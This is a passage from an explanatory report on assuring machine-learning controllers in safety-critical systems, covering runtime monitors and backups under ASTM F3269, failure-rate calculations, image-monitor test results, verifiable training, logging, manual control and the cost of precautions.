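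| Recovery function | It is available when selected, uses only checked data and keeps the system within its limits |
| Complex function | Nothing to normal aviation standards, although ASTM warns against using the arrangement to excuse a poor design |

Control can return to the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again. Designers should prevent rapid switching back and forth, for example by keeping the pump's backup in control until the pressure drops below 8 bar. They should also set an acceptable rate of false alarms, for which the standard gives no figure.

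The designers must also work out where the protection applies. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which they can assure the monitor, and $D_{RF}$ the set in which they can assure at least one recovery function, the system may operate only in

$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M.$$

For example, if the pump's monitor works at flows of up to 900 litres per second but the backup can handle only 700, the neural network must not set the flow above 700.

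Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and backup need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a neural network's mistake could destroy an airliner, these three parts need level A. Certifying a simple backup to that level is still much easier than certifying a neural network. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that software that processes the AI's inputs or outputs may need the same level as the monitor. Designers also have to rule out AI failures that disable the monitor, such as a controller using up all the memory on a computer it shares with the monitor.

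### What a monitor adds, in numbers

Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one mistake in 10,000. If the backup always works, the rate of dangerous failures is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

or one in about 1,140 years. But perhaps 1% of the controller's mistakes come from a frozen pressure sensor that the monitor also uses, so the monitor misses all of those. The rate is then

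$$10^{-3} \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 10^{-4}) \approx 10^{-5} \text{ per hour},$$

or one in 11 years. Making the monitor 100 times better at catching the other 99% of mistakes would hardly change this. Giving it a separate sensor would help far more.

The rate also depends on how reliable the backup is. If no mistakes automatically defeat the monitor but the backup fails one time in 1,000, the rate is about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, 11 times the original figure.

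Testing can rarely show that a monitor misses only one mistake in 10,000. By the rule for failure-free tests, the monitor would have to catch 30,000 mistakes in a row, and the controller would take 30 million hours to make that many. Testers can stage mistakes, but they must then show that these resemble real ones. For a pressure monitor, engineers can instead prove from the pump's physics that a trigger at 8.8 bar leaves enough time, but they cannot do this for a monitor that checks whether a neural network has interpreted an image correctly.

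### How well monitors catch mistakes about images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range for a landing. The second compared simple features of the image, such as brightness, with the training images. The third looked for unusual values inside the network. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

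These are the results, as shares of all images:

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image features | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the wrong answers, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Of the answers they accepted, 17.7% were wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have cut accepted wrong answers from 20.2% to 12.0% of all images, so most of the reduction came from accepting fewer images.

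Results on artificially damaged images depended on the type of damage. The image monitor rejected every heavily blurred picture, including those the network got right. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, the image and internal monitors together still accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many right answers for a safety-critical system, though the monitors were deliberately simple and better ones may do well enough.

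More sophisticated monitors have done better. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor that compares a detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision model to predict when the detector will miss a person. With the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without a monitor. In unfamiliar images of rain, snow and fog, the figure was 71.4%.

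The best result comes from *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), whose monitor caught 29 of the 31 cases in which a network missed a pedestrian without any warning. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes. With only 31 cases, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. In both cases the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, while the monitor's rules checked mainly for low confidence and inconsistency.

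If the controller in the earlier calculation had this monitor, and the monitor missed two of every 31 mistakes, the rate of dangerous failures would be about $6.5 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, 650 times the original figure. A monitor is therefore much more valuable for a pump or a power line, where it can compare a measurement with a limit, than for a camera.

### A narrower operational design domain

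Narrowing the conditions in which a system may operate gives testers fewer situations to cover and solvers a smaller range to search. On Venzke and colleagues' test grids, narrowing the range of demand made the neural networks' worst violations much smaller, but it meant the networks could not be used at peak demand.

A narrow domain improves reliability only if it excludes the difficult cases. In the runway experiment, the network was wrong on about 22% of images outside the intended landing range and on about 20% of those inside it. Keeping to the range would have made the conditions easier to describe in a safety case but would barely have improved accuracy. Equipment must also be able to detect whether conditions are within the domain's limits. The experiment's domain required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the images came without weather data.

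### Training networks to be easier to verify

Two networks can give exactly the same answers and still differ in how easy they are to verify. The network used earlier to explain solvers calculates

$$y = \max(0,x) + \max(0,1-x)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 3. A quick way to bound $y$ is to work out the range of each part separately. The first part lies between 0 and 3, and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ must lie between 0 and 4. This is correct but too loose to prove that $y$ is at least 1. Another network,

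$$y = 1 + \max(0,x-1),$$

gives the same answer for every $x$ in the range. Here the quick method gives a range of 1 to 3, which proves the property immediately.

Developers can train networks to be more like the second one by calculating quick bounds like these during training and penalising the network if the bounds allow a wrong answer. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes the trade-off for image classifiers. Networks trained on examples of deliberate attacks withstand similar attacks well, but verification tools cannot certify them in a reasonable time. Networks trained on bounds are easy to certify but less accurate on ordinary images.

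Newer methods train networks on a mixture of attacks and bounds. In De Palma's experiments, such a network also learned to imitate the internal values of one trained only on attacks. This significantly improved the balance between accuracy and certified robustness on standard image tests, and the imitating network was much easier to certify than the one it imitated. But networks that tools can verify still perform worse than those trained without regard to verification.

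Other methods change the structure that the solver searches. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes training that encourages hidden units to stay either on or off throughout the input range. If only 20 of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network could switch, there would be about a million combinations to check instead of 10⁹⁰. The survey also covers networks made entirely of logic gates, which solvers for logical formulas can analyse more efficiently.

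In Giraud and colleagues' largest grid network, the training that tightened the proved voltage limit also increased the average error at individual loads.

### Separate modules or end-to-end training

Developers can build a driving system from separate modules, with one network to find obstacles, another to predict their movements and a planner to choose a route. Or they can train a single network end to end, from camera images to steering and braking.

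With separate modules, testers can measure how often the first one misses an obstacle and calculate how those misses affect the vehicle. The freight train's hazard rate comes from this kind of calculation. A monitor can also check intermediate results. In Salako and Muhammad's example system, a checking channel evaluates both the intermediate and the final outputs of the driving software. An end-to-end network may have no output that indicates a person ahead, so testers and monitors can judge only what the car does.

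Dividing a system into modules can reduce performance because each module passes on only part of its information. If the first module reports a pedestrian's position but not that she is looking at her phone, the planner cannot allow for her distraction. Developers can give an end-to-end network extra outputs that list the obstacles it has detected. But the network's steering and braking may not depend on that list, so a correct list does not show that the car will brake.

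### Frozen versions and detailed logs

Freezing the software lets test results and operating experience accumulate for a single version. But known faults then stay in service, and the system cannot learn from new data. Waymo instead updates the software in its cars, and every update leaves some doubt about how far the miles driven on earlier versions apply to the new one.

A runtime monitor makes updates easier. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to verify the monitor and backup again when the main controller changes, and one aim of the 2021 edition of F3269 is to allow such upgrades after certification. But the hourly failure rate can still rise while the proof remains valid. If an update makes the controller's mistakes ten times as frequent, the $10^{-7}$ in the earlier calculation becomes $10^{-6}$, even if the monitor and backup work as before. An update could also introduce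 a kind of mistake that the monitor cannot detect.

Detailed logs have almost no effect on performance, although they take storage and staff time. Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the software version, inputs and operating conditions for every decision, so that analysts can later judge whether the decision was right. With these records, an assessor can count each type of failure separately and exclude miles driven with an older software version.

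Better logs can also make a safety claim harder to support. In one scenario, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it. A company that wants quick approval therefore has some reason to keep vague records, so a regulator may have to specify what those records must contain.

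### Preserved manual control

If people can still run the equipment, the company can test how well they do it. At the pump station, 59 unannounced drills with no failures would show, with 95% confidence, that staff fail to take over safely no more than 5% of the time. With ten staff each doing two drills a year, this would take three years. The company has to pay for the practice, and it may have to run the automatic system more slowly so that people have time to react.

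F3269 allows a person to serve as the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that learns in flight and has a conventional backup, with the pilot as the second line of defence. The pilot adds the most protection when the pilot and the conventional backup are unlikely to fail together. The F-16 accident shows the limit of relying on a person, since the student could not respond to the warnings and the aircraft fell about 9,000 feet in under ten seconds.

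### What operators can add after deployment

The Air Force began installing its collision avoidance system in F-16s in 2014, when the aircraft were already in service. Other choices are much harder to make late:

| Choice | Can an operator add it later? | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and backup | Often, if a switch can intercept the controller's commands | Changes to the equipment, and years without protection |
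| Narrower domain | Yes, immediately | Customers lose a service they may rely on |
| Network that is easier to verify | Only by retraining or replacing it | Much of the test evidence for the old network |
| Separate modules | Rarely, without a new design | Nearly all the evidence for the old system |
| Frozen version | Yes | The record of earlier versions counts only in part |
| Detailed logs | Only for future operation | Nobody can recover details that the system never recorded |
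| Manual control | Yes, but slowly | New equipment, and training for staff who have lost the skill |

An operator who buys a finished product usually cannot retrain or redesign it. The buyer therefore has to settle these choices in the contract.

### Whether better tools will make early restrictions unnecessary

Verification tools are improving quickly. Checks on the ACAS Xu networks that took hours in 2017 now take minutes at most. Ammann expects AI to make proofs about much larger systems practical. If that happens, a company that accepts a less accurate network so that today's solvers can verify it may needlessly lose years of better performance.

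This is a good argument against strict limits on network size, especially where a monitor and backup already provide protection. It is a weaker argument against the other design choices. A faster solver cannot recover missing logs or train operators, and it still needs a specification. Nobody has one that defines "drive safely" in terms of camera images. De Palma also notes that the tools have improved steadily but still fail on networks trained only to withstand attacks. In the worst case, their running time grows exponentially with network size.

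Ammann acknowledges that it may be impossible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. For automated control, she instead describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, with a certificate for how the three behave together. Better tools would make this arrangement easier to certify, but the equipment would still have to include the monitor and the backup.

A better tool may also show that the system is unsafe, as Bak and Tran's analysis did for the early ACAS Xu networks. If the operator has already removed the manual controls, it must either run a system with a known flaw or shut down the service.

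A precaution is worth its price if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. If keeping the pump station's manual panel and running drills costs £20,000 a year, the precaution costs £200,000 over ten years. If restoring manual control later would cost £1 million, then on these costs alone the precaution is worthwhile when the chance of needing manual control within those ten years is above 20%. If the station would also have to close for months during the rebuilding, costing another £3 million, the threshold falls to 5%.
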